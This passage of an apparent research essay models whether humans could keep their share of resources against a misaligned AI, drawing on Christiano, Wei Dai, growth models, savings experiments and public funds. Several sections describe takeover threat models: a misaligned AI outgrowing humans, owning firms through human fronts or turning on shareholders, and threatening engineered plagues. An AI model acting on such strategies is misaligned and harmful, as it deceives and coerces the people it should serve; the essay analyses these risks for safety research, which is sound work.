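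Humans also have to avoid repeating the division. Suppose the next generation inherits the 9.9 units and, like its parents, keeps a tenth for the future and consumes the rest. The human-to-AI ratio falls to 0.99 to 1, and the AI now owns slightly more than half. If a third generation did the same, humans would be left with 9%. If each generation instead kept half, the AI would be ahead after seven divisions. The return on capital doesn't affect these numbers, because both sides grow equally fast between divisions.

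Existing people might also reopen the division. In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai pointed out that the claim that it happens only once may be false if people's values are inconsistent over time. For example, a woman might always care ten times as much about the current year as about any later one, and equally about all the later ones. Today she would choose to spend a lot this year and save strictly from January, and she would expect to keep to that plan. But when January comes, she cares most about the new year and wants to put off saving again.

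The strategy-stealing assumption makes consumption hard to avoid, because people are supposed to keep flexible influence, and they may later decide to consume it. A fund that nobody could open would prevent this, but it would also be useless to people once they had worked out what they wanted.

### Will short-term wishes lose their influence anyway?

Christiano gave a reason for ignoring short-term preferences in an earlier essay, *Why might the future be good?* (2013). He argued that selection favours patience in politics as well as in investing, because people who care what government looks like in a hundred years will use their influence on that instead of on winning this year's fights. Eventually, preferences about one's own near future would lose nearly all their influence, and society would mostly reflect what people want in the long term.

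This may be true of society as a whole and still be bad for humans. Selection favors patience in humans and AIs alike, so the influence that impatient people lose goes to whoever is most patient, which could be the misaligned AI. If no human saved as much as the AI, selection would eliminate human influence along with humans' short-term preferences.

The argument also requires that people can pass on their values reliably, which Christiano thought machine intelligence could make possible. When a reader objected that the essay assumed people would manage this in time, Christiano agreed that he hadn't addressed how values might change during the transition to machine intelligence. He thought people would more likely than not handle this, but put the chance below 90%.

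### Costs that a separate fund would not escape

Christiano admits that two kinds of preference don't fit neatly into a division between short-term and long-term spending. People may have scruples about how they acquire resources, which could give an AI without those scruples an advantage. They may also find it hard to separate their role as the source of an aligned AI's values from their role as what it protects.

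Wei Dai reports turning down an invitation to invest in the first funding round of the AI company Anthropic, to avoid adding to the risk of human extinction from AI. That round valued the company at $1 billion, and by 2025 it was planning a round at $170 billion. An early stake would have grown by less than 170-fold, because later investors received new shares, but the scruple was still expensive. Dai asked how people are supposed to copy a misaligned AI's strategy if they consider that strategy unethical.

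In the comments, Dai suggested a darker version, in which the most efficient way to gain resources is to run huge numbers of computer processes that suffer. An AI might choose such a method so that humans wouldn't copy it. Christiano replied that he wasn't sure whether this would be possible.

Scruples reduce the return on capital, unlike consumption, which reduces the fraction of returns that people reinvest. People whose scruples cut their return from 30% to 27% fall behind as fast as if they consumed a tenth of their returns every year. Setting wealth aside in a fund doesn't help, because the fund's owners have the same scruples about how it makes money. Christiano thinks strong scruples probably do break the strategy-stealing assumption, unless the majority can agree to crush anyone unscrupulous.

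The other complication is that an aligned AI may depend on living people. If its goal is "whatever Paul wants", it needs to keep Paul alive to tell it what that is, and to stop anyone from changing what he wants. An AI that makes paperclips doesn't need a living adviser, so it could threaten to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems that people rely on. But its dependence on complicated machinery may also be a weakness, so Christiano isn't sure which side is more fragile.

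People could defend themselves by retreating somewhere safe. In the extreme case, aligned AI could put them in cold storage and revive them after the contest. Christiano thinks this would work, but that most people would be very unhappy if it became necessary. He considers it almost certain that it won't become necessary. Protecting people from manipulation could require a greater sacrifice, because they might have to stop talking to almost everyone.

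A shelter with a fixed running cost would be a small expense for a side whose capital earns 30% a year. But if an attacker spends more on attacks as it gets richer, defenders might have to spend a constant fraction of their returns on protection. That would be as damaging as any other consumption that grows in proportion to wealth, and people couldn't choose to go without it.

Christiano expects, though not confidently, that neither complication will matter much in practice, because most of what people want in the short term is compatible with defending themselves and gathering resources. How far he is right depends on the size of the handicap. If humans start with a 99-to-1 advantage, they would lose their majority after about 1,500 years with a handicap equal to 1% of returns, and after 51 years with a handicap of 30%.

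### Would people regret the choice?

Wei Dai commented that the one-time claim was "too glib" even if it was true. People who thought carefully enough about their values might reach a stable view, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium, and wish they had given the long term much more weight. They would then have given up nearly a tenth of what they most valued for pleasures they now considered minor.

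Christiano agreed that people might not understand or care enough about the long term. He was particularly worried that they would hand resources to a misaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. This would be much worse than if they stopped competing to enjoy themselves. If humans consume a tenth of their wealth once, they still hold 98.9% of all the wealth that remains, but if they give that tenth to the AI, they hold only 89.1%.

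What people eventually want may matter more than the exact size of their share. In *Why might the future be good?*, Christiano guessed that a future shaped by humanity's long-term preferences might be ten times worse, by his own values, than one shaped by his preferences alone. That difference is far bigger than the difference between 99% and 91% of the future. Dai's objection is still a good one, because people who regretted the choice would have lost something they could have kept, but they wouldn't have lost most of what they cared about.

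Dai also objected that an AI which defers to its user inherits the user's mistakes, which led to an exchange about what Christiano meant by a short-term wish. Christiano had in mind a user who asks for money and for continued control of whatever the AI builds, not one who tells it to start a car company because car companies are profitable. Dai pointed out that Christiano's earlier writing gave much narrower examples, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday or fixing a bug without creating new ones. An AI that only ran errands like these would hardly keep up with a rival that planned decades ahead.

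The discussion became confusing enough that another commenter, Issa Rice, listed six things that "short-term" could mean. Christiano then explained which of them he meant.

| What the term might describe | Short | Long | Christiano's meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the outcomes happen | Soon | In the distant future | Short |
| How the AI decides | It picks the next action by how good the person would judge it | It pursues an open-ended goal | Short |
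| How much the person has reflected | They say what they want now | They have thought about it for a very long time | Long |
| How far the AI searches for plans | It makes a limited search | It finds surprising consequences | Either |
| What the AI aims at | "Whatever the user wants" | The particular things the user in fact wants | Either |
| Whether people can follow the plan | They understand it | They can only evaluate it, with help from other AIs | Neither |

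Christiano's AI would help with what a person wants soon, but it would use the judgement the person would have after reflection. He added that the errand-running designs were steps in training, and that the AI people finally used would learn from an even smarter one. That smarter AI would know as much as any misaligned AI about which resources were worth having.

The researcher Abram Demski pointed out that an AI serving people's short-term preferences on reflection might feed them candy, since on reflection they do like the taste and avoid candy only because of its later effects. Christiano replied that by short-term preferences he meant preferences about the near future that take account of later consequences, and that he was usually thinking of control, knowledge and resources. He said that wanting something soon for its own sake was "not a thing I often think about".

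Christiano's reply answers the worry that an aligned AI would plan poorly, because a person who asks for influence can leave the planning to the AI. But it doesn't address consumption, because the same person also wants things like candy. An excellent planner could explain how much future influence the person would give up by taking a holiday and then, if they still wanted to go, book it.

Dai and Christiano settled some points. Dai accepted that making an AI corrigible, so that it lets people correct it or shut it down, is not the same as making it satisfy their preferences on reflection. Christiano accepted that an AI that easily learns to be corrigible could still fail if it wasn't trying to do the right thing, and he thought this was the main way things would go wrong.

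Christiano and Dai didn't settle whether a deferential AI can compete. Christiano argued that if people expect their rivals' resources to be more useful than their own, an AI acting in their interest would gather the same kind of resources. Dai compared this to playing chess against a superhuman AI, where a player may know that the opponent is getting the better position but can only respond by letting their own AI choose every move. The exchange ended there because Christiano no longer had time to continue.

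He also thought it might be worth making an AI corrigible in all cases, even when its user would on reflection prefer otherwise, in case the AI had misjudged the user. An AI built this way to manage a long-term fund would presumably release the money whenever its owners insisted, even if they would later regret it, which makes the division harder to maintain.

### How consumption differs from the other failures

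Lukas Finnveden, also in the comments, classifies the failures in a way that helps compare consumption with the rest. Some failures occur because some goals are easier to pursue than others, for instance because it's easier to form coalitions around simple goals or to persuade people of some values. In the growth model, a rival with an easier goal earns a higher return on its capital.

Other failures arise because the contest isn't zero-sum. Suppose an asteroid defense system would cost 3% of everyone's returns. Humans own 99% of what it would protect, so they would probably build it even if the misaligned AI paid nothing, and the AI would be protected for free. A small group can also gain from threats that a larger group wouldn't want to copy.

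Wei Dai uses a simple game to show how badly this can go for the side that cares about more than winning. Two players take turns deciding whether to press a button. Whoever presses it has a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of making both players lose. If neither presses it, each has a 50% chance of winning. Either player can also surrender and let the other win. Bob values only his own victory, at 3. Alice values her own victory at 3 and Bob's at 2.

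Alice goes first. She knows that if she passes, Bob will press, because a 60% chance of winning is better for him than 50%. Passing is therefore worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to her. Pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, and surrendering is worth 2, so she surrenders. Bob wins without pressing the button because he is willing to risk destroying everything and Alice would rather avoid it.

Consumption, which Finnveden grouped with people's other wants, differs from these failures because people benefit from it. Alice only avoids a disaster by surrendering, whereas people who consume nine tenths of their wealth get food, travel and medicine in return. Christiano's 10% figure leaves out this benefit because it counts only long-run influence.

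Finnveden's classification leaves out two of Christiano's failures, including changes in values between generations. Christiano wasn't very worried about these changes, partly because he thought later generations might be wiser. But a wiser generation could still be impatient, and each new generation could reopen the division.

Carlsmith's "locust-like" values break the strategy-stealing assumption in a different way. If the fastest way to grow is to burn resources, people who are saving resources for the long term can match a locust only by destroying what they are saving. Humans who stopped consuming altogether would avoid the failure Christiano described but would still be at a disadvantage against a locust.

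Bargaining wouldn't help much either. Carlsmith compares cooperating with locusts to cooperating with a program that always betrays its partner.

Locust-like values might also develop on the human side. Carlsmith suggests that anyone who starts to value growth for its own sake may gain a competitive advantage, so selection could push everyone in that direction. The managers of a fund that had reinvested everything for ten thousand years might no longer see any reason to pay out. The fund would then have kept the human share of resources without making people any better off.

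Carlsmith leaves open that a world run by locusts could have some value, because locusts would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, and any mind that can reflect on itself may turn out to be conscious. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks the parties who would be negotiating over space are fairly unlikely to have strongly locust-like values. If he is right, human consumption is the more likely problem, because people will certainly want to consume.

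### When the assumption survives

Christiano concluded that strategy-stealing "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation to act on while studying how it could fail. Consumption doesn't defeat strategy-stealing as long as people set aside part of their wealth for the long run, even a tenth, and nobody spends it later. Without such a fund, people's spending has to grow more slowly than their wealth.

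The wealth humans set aside must also earn almost as much as the AI's, because a one-time loss leaves much less room for any other disadvantage. Suppose the AI's wealth grows ten trillionfold before resources run out. If humans consume nine tenths of their wealth at the start, with no other handicap, they finish with 91% of the total. If they consume nothing, but their scruples, slow approvals and spending on protection reduce their returns by a tenth, they finish with 83%. If both happen, they finish with 33%. If the handicap were only 1% of returns, the same initial consumption would leave them with 88%.

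A handicap of 1% is plausible only if aligned AI can judge which resources are valuable about as well as its rival can, and if protecting people doesn't take more resources whenever the rival gains resources. The rival must also want its resources for something other than using them up to grow, or people must be able to stop it from growing that way.

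## Would people consume less if they saw a rival growing?

People who saw a misaligned AI outgrowing them might start to spend less. They would first have to want to save, which depends on what each of them would gain by it. They would then have to keep saving for decades, which is a commitment problem, since people who mean to save may still overspend. We can learn a good deal from growth models and the historical record about whether people would want to save.

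### A race to be rich in time

Competition makes people save far more in the model from *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025). Households expect an AI to replace all human labour, but they don't know which year it will arrive. Until then they earn wages and choose how much to consume and how much capital to buy. When the AI arrives, productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year, and the wages people used to earn go to whoever controls the AI. The total amount of AI labour is fixed, so one household can only get more of it if another gets less.

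A household's share of AI labour is proportional to its wealth on the day the AI arrives, raised to a power λ. If λ = 0, every household gets the same amount. A household that is twice as rich as another gets twice as much if λ = 1 and four times as much if λ = 2. Maresca took the odds of the AI arriving each year from the researcher Ajeya Cotra and the forecasting site Metaculus. The table gives the interest rate on a one-year loan in the first year.

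| How strongly wealth counts | Cotra's forecast | Metaculus forecast |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 3.05% | 3.07% |
| λ = 1 | 9.85% | 16.34% |
| λ = 2 | 10.50% | 17.70% |
| λ = 4 | 10.87% | 18.51% |

Interest rates rise because households that lend money can't use it to buy capital, which would give them a claim on AI labour. But the return on capital falls, because households are buying so much of it.

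With λ = 1, households begin by saving about 80% of output. With λ = 0, they expect the same growth but have nothing to compete for, and their saving is negative for the first 5 to 12 years. They use up capital because they expect to be much richer later. So the prospect of an AI boom can make people spend more, and competition over who will own the AI makes them save.

The households in the model all start equally rich and have the same beliefs, so they save the same amount and nobody gets ahead. Maresca calls this a form of prisoner's dilemma, because they would all be better off if they agreed to save less. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader objected that the extra saving would help pay for data centres and bring the benefits of AI sooner. In the model, investment has no effect on when the AI arrives. Maresca thought the criticism was reasonable but expected racing to matter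 as well, and quoted Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who had predicted that companies would build too much because everybody would race.

In a contest with a misaligned AI, even a wasteful race between households to save more would help, because humans would own the machines they bought. If people reinvested 80% of their returns under full automation, an AI that started with 1% of all capital and reinvested everything would need 77 years to catch up. But the race between households ends when the AI arrives, because its arrival settles who controls AI labour. People would lose this reason to save just as saving began to determine how fast their capital grew.

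Maresca describes the 80% figure as extreme and expects real households to respond less. Most of them probably don't share the forecasters' beliefs, and Americans currently save only about 4% of their after-tax income.

Companies and governments may behave more like the model. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year, or every 20 months if it reinvested only half of that output. People consume about four fifths of output today, partly because a new factory is of little use without workers to staff it. Binder thinks that whoever controlled the machines would probably reinvest more than half to keep up with competitors. At those speeds, a rival that reinvested everything would catch up in just under 17 years with people who reinvested half.

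### Who saves for humanity?

Households in the strategic model save because each hopes to end up richer than its neighbours. Humanity's share of the future is a public good, like clean air, that benefits people whether or not they contributed. A person who saves more keeps the extra wealth, but they already took that into account when deciding how much to save. If they saved even more for humanity's sake, they would give up all of that consumption themselves and receive almost none of the collective benefit.

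Suppose there are 1,000 people, and each can give up comforts worth 10 units of well-being to them. If they all do, humans' share of the future rises from 50% to 90%, which is worth 100 units to each person, for a net gain of 90 each. But one person who does this alone raises the human share by only 0.04 percentage points, which is worth 0.1 units to them. A purely self-interested person would not give up 10 units to gain 0.1. With eight billion people instead of 1,000, the gain to that person would be about a hundred-millionth of a unit.

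The lone saver also provides 0.1 units to each of the other 999 people, or about 100 in total. If the saver cared about a stranger's gain a tenth as much as their own, saving would be just worthwhile. The same is true with eight billion people, because the gain to each person shrinks as the number of people grows. But a tenth is a lot of concern for a stranger, given how little most households give away.

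A more frightening rival would make the collective benefit of saving larger. If keeping the larger share were worth 1,000 units to each person instead of 100, a lone saver would still give up 10 units to gain only 1. But saving would now be worthwhile to anyone who cared about strangers at least about a hundredth as much as themselves. So a visible threat might persuade mildly altruistic people to save, while selfish people would still leave the saving to others.

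Being divided could disadvantage humans even more if the AI labour an owner gets rises more than proportionally with their wealth (λ > 1), which Maresca thinks may well be the case. With λ = 2, a single human owner with 99% of all capital would get 9,801 times as much AI labour as a misaligned AI with 1%. If 9,801 people split that 99% equally and competed separately, they would together get only as much as the AI. A million separate owners would together get about 1% of all AI labour. Humans could avoid this by pooling their wealth, for instance in large companies.

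### What people gave up in the Second World War

Governments have overcome this kind of public-good problem in wartime by making everyone contribute. In Britain, consumption per person fell by about 15% between 1938 and the later years of the war. The government rationed food, clothing and petrol, and military spending rose from about 7% of national income to more than half.

Americans gave up less. According to the official accounts, total consumption fell by about 2% in 1942, but by 1944 it was about 16% higher than in 1939. Output had nearly doubled, partly because millions of unemployed people had found work, so consumption's share of output fell from about 72% to 48%. Households saved roughly a quarter of their after-tax income at the peak. The economic historian Robert Higgs argues that the official figures overstate consumption, because price controls hid inflation and many goods got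 worse or disappeared.

A cut as large as Britain's would not help much against a misaligned AI. If people consumed 95.9% of their returns, as American households do today, and then cut their consumption by 15%, they would reinvest 18.5% of their returns. At a 30% return, the AI would then catch up in 19 years instead of 16.

The American pattern, in which consumption grew much more slowly than output, is more promising. Suppose people began by consuming half of their returns, then let their consumption rise by 3% a year, about as fast as it did in wartime America. At a 30% return, all their future consumption would cost 56% of their starting wealth, and they would eventually hold 97.8% of all capital. If they instead always consumed half of their returns, the AI would catch up in 31 years. So people might not have to lower their standard of living, provided they accepted leaving most of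 the new wealth unspent.

People would also have to invest what they saved. Wartime saving mostly paid for tanks and bombers, which don't produce anything. Britain let its factories and houses wear out, sold foreign assets, and lost about a quarter of its prewar wealth. People who were afraid of a misaligned AI might likewise consume much less and spend all the savings on defence, which could keep them safe but would not help them grow.

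Both countries' economies were much closer to Solow's growth model than to the AK model, because workers were scarce once the unemployed had jobs. Saving less during the war would have changed how much capital people had afterwards, but not their long-run growth rate.

The restraint didn't last long, either. By 1947 Americans were saving less than a tenth of their income. The British put up with rationing while an enemy was bombing their cities, but it continued until 1954, and impatience with it helped the Conservatives win the 1951 election. A contest with a misaligned AI could require similar restraint for a century, perhaps without anything as frightening as an air raid.

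### Forced saving in the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union held down consumption for much longer, and its leaders also justified this by pointing to foreign rivals. Stalin said in 1931 that the country was 50 to 100 years behind the most advanced economies and had ten years to catch up. The economist Abram Bergson estimated that household consumption fell from about 80% of output in 1928 to about 53% in 1937, as the state moved resources into heavy industry. Millions of people died in the famine of 1932–33, when officials kept taking grain from starving villages.

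Soviet planners had a theory that resembled the AK model. In 1928 Grigory Feldman, an economist at the state planning agency, published a model in which long-run growth depended on how much of the machine-building industry's output went back into machine building. The model assumed there would always be enough workers. If that had been true of the Soviet Union, it could have outgrown countries that consumed more.

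For a time the theory seemed to work, because millions of peasants could move into factories. Soviet output grew by nearly 6% a year in the 1950s. By the early 1980s it was growing by about 2% a year, even though investment had risen to around a third of output. Angus Maddison estimated that Soviet output per person was 30% of the American level in 1950, 36% in 1973 and 30% in 1990. Americans consumed a larger share of their output throughout this period.

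The economists William Easterly and Stanley Fischer attributed much of the Soviet slowdown to the difficulty of replacing workers with machines. On their account, returns fell as machines accumulated, as in Solow's model, but especially fast. The historian Robert Allen put more of the blame on bad investments, such as expensive attempts to modernise old factories instead of building new ones.

If a shortage of workers was the main problem, full automation would remove it, and Feldman's model would describe a real economy. But even then, bad investments would lower the return on capital. A government that earned 20% a year on its capital and reinvested 90% of that would increase its capital by 18% a year, while people who earned 30% and reinvested 70% would increase theirs by 21%.

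### Could autocracies outgrow democracies?

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that authoritarian countries might build up their industry faster because they can sustain a higher saving rate or are more willing to ignore environmental rules. Power could then shift away from democracies, perhaps decisively. Suppose an autocracy and a democracy start out equally rich and both earn 30% a year on their wealth, but the autocracy reinvests 70% of its returns and the democracy 35%. After 22 years, the autocracy is ten times as rich as the democracy. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?* (Davidson, 2025) explores scenarios in which the leading country comes to control more than 99% of world output. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the work humans do.

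Autocracies have historically had some advantage in building industry, but not in overall growth. *Regimes and industrialization* uses 200 years of data from most of the world's countries and concludes that industrialisation is one of the few areas where autocracies may do significantly better than democracies. It argues that autocratic leaders depend on different social groups, have different security concerns and can use different policies, all of which favour heavy industry. *The Personalist Penalty* compares growth under several definitions of autocracy and finds that whenever autocracies grow more slowly than democracies, the difference is concentrated in regimes where one person or a small elite holds power.

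Guests on Forethought's podcast *ForeCast* discussed this question several times in 2026. In the January episode, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discussed why authoritarian regimes might have a structural advantage during explosive industrial growth, and whether such a regime could lose the race to AGI and still dominate industry. They also discussed why having twice a rival's GDP might be worth 30 years of technological progress, enough for military dominance. In March, Trammell discussed whether autocracies could outgrow democracies after AGI.

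Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein discussed another reason in Forethought's July episode. Rulers today need human officials and soldiers to stay in power, but loyal AI systems could replace them. Those supporters presumably expect rewards, so a ruler who didn't need them could reinvest more. But such a regime would be completely personalist, and personalist regimes have the worst growth record. If personalist rulers do badly because nobody dares to correct them, obedient AI officials might not help. The ruler would also need those officials to be aligned.

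Rulers might still have to worry about unrest. In *Automation and Repression*, Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026) model a state that represents the owners of capital and faces workers who may revolt as inequality rises. The state can limit automation, share income through taxes, or repress its opponents. It prefers repression unless the threat of revolt is quite weak or there is very little capital, and as capital accumulates it automates more and represses more. If the economy starts as a democracy, growing automation encourages the owners to support a coup. A state that chose repression would not have to share income, but it would have to pay for the repression.

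Democracies might have trouble keeping capital even if their citizens were willing to save. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to make it easier for a democracy to redistribute income, because high taxes would no longer discourage work. But capital could also move abroad faster. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, earns 100% a year, and puts all new investment into the one with lower taxes. After one year, that country has at least twice as much of the investor's capital as the other. At a 5% return, it would take a little over eight years to have twice as much.

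An autocracy that outgrew every other country might protect the human share against a misaligned AI, much as a few very thrifty individuals could. One ruler would then decide how to use most of that share. Rivalry between countries could also make democracies save more. Binder calculates that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. Governments that saw a rival pull ahead might restrain consumption even if they had never worried about misaligned AI.

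### Rivals that are hidden, slow or useful

A misaligned AI might give people less warning than a hostile government would. It might own companies through human fronts, so that its factories looked like anyone else's. It might also control a company whose shares people held in their pensions. The company's growth would then look like growth in human wealth, until the AI stopped acting in the shareholders' interest.

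The longer people take to notice a rival's growth, the smaller the share of capital they can keep. Suppose people reinvest 35% of their returns while the AI, starting with 1% of all capital, reinvests everything. At a 30% return, the AI has only 2.6% after five years, which would be easy to miss. After 12 years it has about 10%, and if people noticed then and began to reinvest everything, they could keep the remaining 90%. If they noticed after 24 years, they would keep only about half.

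People might not worry about a rival's slow growth even if they knew about it. If they reinvested 90% of their returns, their share would fall from 99% to 98.7% over ten years, while they became about 15 times richer. A politician would find it hard to win an election by promising to stop that decline. Seeing a rival grow also doesn't guarantee keeping up with it. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist, has pointed out that English aristocrats could see what was happening during the Industrial Revolution, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth.

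People might not even want the rival to stop growing if it sold them things they liked. In a scenario in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), humans gradually lose control of an automated economy but don't revolt, because at first it makes their lives better and resistance seems pointless. Automated companies build houses faster and more cheaply, farms produce more food at lower prices, and people love the entertainment that AI makes for them.

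For each customer, refusing to buy from such a rival is much like saving for humanity's sake. Suppose a misaligned AI's company sells a family a house for $20,000 less than anyone else would, and the AI makes a $20,000 profit. If the AI reinvests that profit at 30%, it has about $8 million after 20 years. The family gains as much from the deal if it invests the $20,000 it saved at the same return, but not if it spends the money on a bigger kitchen.

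## Can people bind themselves to wait, and would a rival believe it?

The family that saved $20,000 on its house may sincerely plan to invest the money and still spend it on the bigger kitchen. This can happen if the family always cares more about the current year than about later ones, which economists call present bias.

Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, describes it with two numbers, β and δ. A benefit that arrives in t years is worth β × δ^t as much as the same benefit today. Ordinary discounting is δ, which reduces the value by the same fraction for every year of delay, while β reduces it once for any benefit that isn't immediate. In Laibson's illustration, β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99, so a benefit loses about 41% of its value if it is delayed by a year, and 1% of what remains for each further year.

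A woman with these preferences can have 10 units of enjoyment now or, at a 30% return, 13 units next year. The 13 units are worth 7.7 to her today, so she takes the 10. But if she considers the same choice a year in advance, the 10 units are worth 5.9 to her and the 13 are worth 7.6, so she plans to wait, and then takes the 10 when the year is up.

The lost wealth adds up over time. Suppose she lives on capital that pays 30% once a year, and θ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as she gets richer, is 2. Her best plan is to spend 15.9% of her wealth this year and 12.7% in every later year. If she stuck to it, she would be 42 times as rich after 30 years. But every January she makes the same plan again, with the new year as the exception, so she spends 15.9% every year and ends up 15 times as rich.

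A delay can protect her from her own impatience. In Laibson's model, people can hold an asset that takes one period to sell. If our saver had to give a year's notice before withdrawing anything, she would always be choosing between spending next year and spending the year after, and she would choose to wait. Laibson notes that more than two thirds of the assets American households owned in 1994 were hard to sell quickly, such as houses and pensions. But the protection disappears if someone will lend her the money immediately with the asset as security, and AI capital that earned 30% a year would be excellent security. Laibson suggests that easier borrowing may have contributed to the fall in American saving.

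She could also sign a contract to hand over part of her income each year or pay a penalty. Laibson argues that this would probably fail because she and the other party can renegotiate when the time comes, and because American courts generally refuse to enforce a penalty that exceeds the other party's loss. Nobody else loses anything when she fails to save.

### Groups and successors

People who pooled their wealth to compete with a misaligned AI could have this problem even if none of them had present bias. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) gives the example of Constantine and Patience, who choose whatever gives them the highest total well-being. Each day of delay halves the value of a benefit to Constantine but takes only a fifth off its value to Patience. They can each have 10 units today or 15 tomorrow. They don't wait, because 10 units each today total 20, while 15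 each tomorrow are worth 7.5 to Constantine and 12 to Patience, or 19.5 together.

If the same choice is a day further off, the earlier option is worth 13 in total and the later one 13.35, so they plan to wait. Constantine cares so little about distant days that the couple's plans for them follow Patience's preference. As the day approaches, Constantine cares more about it and the couple switch to the earlier option, although neither person's underlying preferences have changed.

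Jackson and Yariv prove that if a group's members discount the future differently, any rule that respects their unanimous wishes, and doesn't just follow one member, will make the group inconsistent over time. In a laboratory experiment, they asked people to choose for others who differed in patience. Three quarters of the choosers showed present bias, and fewer than 2% were consistent.

The couple could avoid this problem by never restarting the calculation. If they kept using the first day's weights on the second day, the totals would still be 13 and 13.35, and they would wait as planned. But Patience's wishes would count for more and more relative to Constantine's, reaching 110 times the weight after ten days. A fund that kept its promises this way would gradually come under the control of its most patient members, and the others would have to accept that.

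New generations make this harder because, unlike the woman who breaks her own January plan, they never agreed to the plan they would have to keep. Laibson took the formula with β and δ from a 1968 model by Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak, in which each generation cares more about its own consumption than about the consumption of all later generations.

The law has sometimes let people protect an inheritance for later generations. Trammell and Patel mention fee tails, which let landowners pass an estate down the family while stopping heirs from selling it. Most Western countries abolished them one or two centuries ago.

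### What savings experiments found

Some people do want to bind themselves. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, worked with a rural bank in the Philippines and surveyed 1,777 of its current and former clients, whom they had randomly divided into three groups. Marketers visited one group, encouraged them to save, and offered them an account that locked their money until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. It paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary account, so the lock was the only financial difference. A second group got the encouragement without the offer, and a third got no visit.

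Of the 710 people who received the offer, 202 opened an account. Women whose survey answers showed present bias were about 16 percentage points more likely to open one. After a year, people assigned to the offer had increased their savings by an average of 411 pesos (about $8) more than people who got no visit, a gain of about 81% on their earlier balance. Half of the locked accounts held only the opening deposit, so a minority of savers produced most of the effect. The average gain over people who got encouragement alone was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, although the offer made people more likely to increase their savings.

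In *Household Decision Making and Savings Impacts* (2006), the same economists report that after two and a half years the gain had shrunk to 33% and was no longer statistically significant. Even the keenest savers stopped using the account after the first year. The economists suggest that the bank might have needed to come back and help people set a new goal.

A lock can also hurt the people who choose it. In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) studied an account that required regular instalments and let savers choose their own penalty for falling behind. According to Hofmann's post of the same title, the bank closed the account and charged the penalty once a saver was three deposits behind. Average savings rose a lot, but 55% of the savers defaulted and lost money. John thinks they may have chosen penalties too small to change their behaviour.

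Save More Tomorrow, an American workplace plan, requires an easier sacrifice. Employees agree in advance to put part of each future pay rise into their pension, so their take-home pay doesn't have to fall. In *Save More Tomorrow*, Thaler and Benartzi (2004) report that 78% of employees offered the plan at the first company joined, and 80% of those were still in it at the fourth pay rise. Participants' saving rate rose from 3.5% to 13.6% of income in 40 months. The employees chose to join, so some might have saved more anyway.

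The same idea would work very well for people who live on AI capital. If they saved as little of their returns as American households save of their income today, a misaligned AI that started with 1% of all capital could catch up in 16 years. But if they promised to reinvest every future increase in their returns and kept the promise, they would never have to cut their spending and would still end up with 80% of all capital. If they reinvested only nine tenths of each increase, the AI would catch up after about 50 years.

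Later evidence suggests they might not keep it. Many American employers now raise pension contributions automatically each year unless employees opt out. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic increases or both. They compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Early results would have suggested that the policies raised saving by an average of 2.6% of income, but the long-run gain was 0.6%, and automatic increases alone added only 0.2%.

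Part of the reason is that employees without these policies also raised their contributions over time. The commitment was also weak. In a wider sample of 21 pension plans, 43% of employees accepted the first scheduled increase and 29% accepted the third. When people changed jobs, they withdrew 42% of the money in their accounts. Choi and colleagues mention another large group of plans in which about 60% accepted the increases. They calculate that with acceptance that high, automatic increases would add 0.9% of income. This tests a default rather than the original plan, which people had to sign up for, but both depend on people leaving a decision alone when they are free to reverse it.

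The job changes are a warning, because a long-term fund would also have moments when somebody had to decide again what to do with the money, such as an inheritance, an election or the replacement of one AI manager by another.

### Three public funds

Governments have tried to save for later generations on a much larger scale. Norway invests the state's oil income in a fund that its government says should benefit "both current and future generations". In 2024 the fund was worth about 4.9 times the mainland economy's yearly output, according to the IMF. Under a rule from 2001, governments aim to spend only the fund's expected return after inflation. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Fiscal policy in 2026* puts this return at 4% a year at first and 3% from the 2018 budget onwards. The government plans to spend 2.7% of the fund in 2026, according to *The Revised National Budget*.

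Parliament could drop the rule, which has no special protection. *The budgetary rule*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, reports that it has broad support across the parties, and all but one of the parties in parliament favoured the stricter 3%. The fund's growth has probably made the rule easier to keep, since 2.7% of the fund now pays for spending equal to 12.6% of the mainland economy's trend output. Blöchliger, writing for the OECD, notes that the rising share of public spending financed by the fund has started a debate about whether Norway needs an additional spending rule.

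In 1976 Alaska's voters approved a constitutional amendment that puts at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a Permanent Fund and bars the legislature from spending the principal. The legislature can spend the earnings by an ordinary majority. Since 1982 the state has used some of them to pay every eligible resident a yearly dividend, which gave almost everyone a reason to defend the fund. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83% of voters opposed using part of the earnings to pay for government. After oil prices fell, the governor cut the 2016 dividend roughly in half, and since 2018 the legislature has regularly used earnings to pay for public services. The principal, which the constitution protects, has survived for 50 years.

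Chad's fund lasted only a few years. A 1999 law reserved a tenth of Chad's direct oil income for future generations. The World Bank had wanted safeguards of this kind before it helped finance a pipeline from Chad's oil fields to Cameroon's coast. Oil began to flow in 2003. At the end of 2005, when the government was short of cash and facing a rebellion, parliament abolished the fund. The Bank suspended its loans and froze the account that received the oil money, Chad threatened to stop pumping oil, and the two sides compromised. In 2008 Chad repaid its pipeline loans early and the Bank withdrew.

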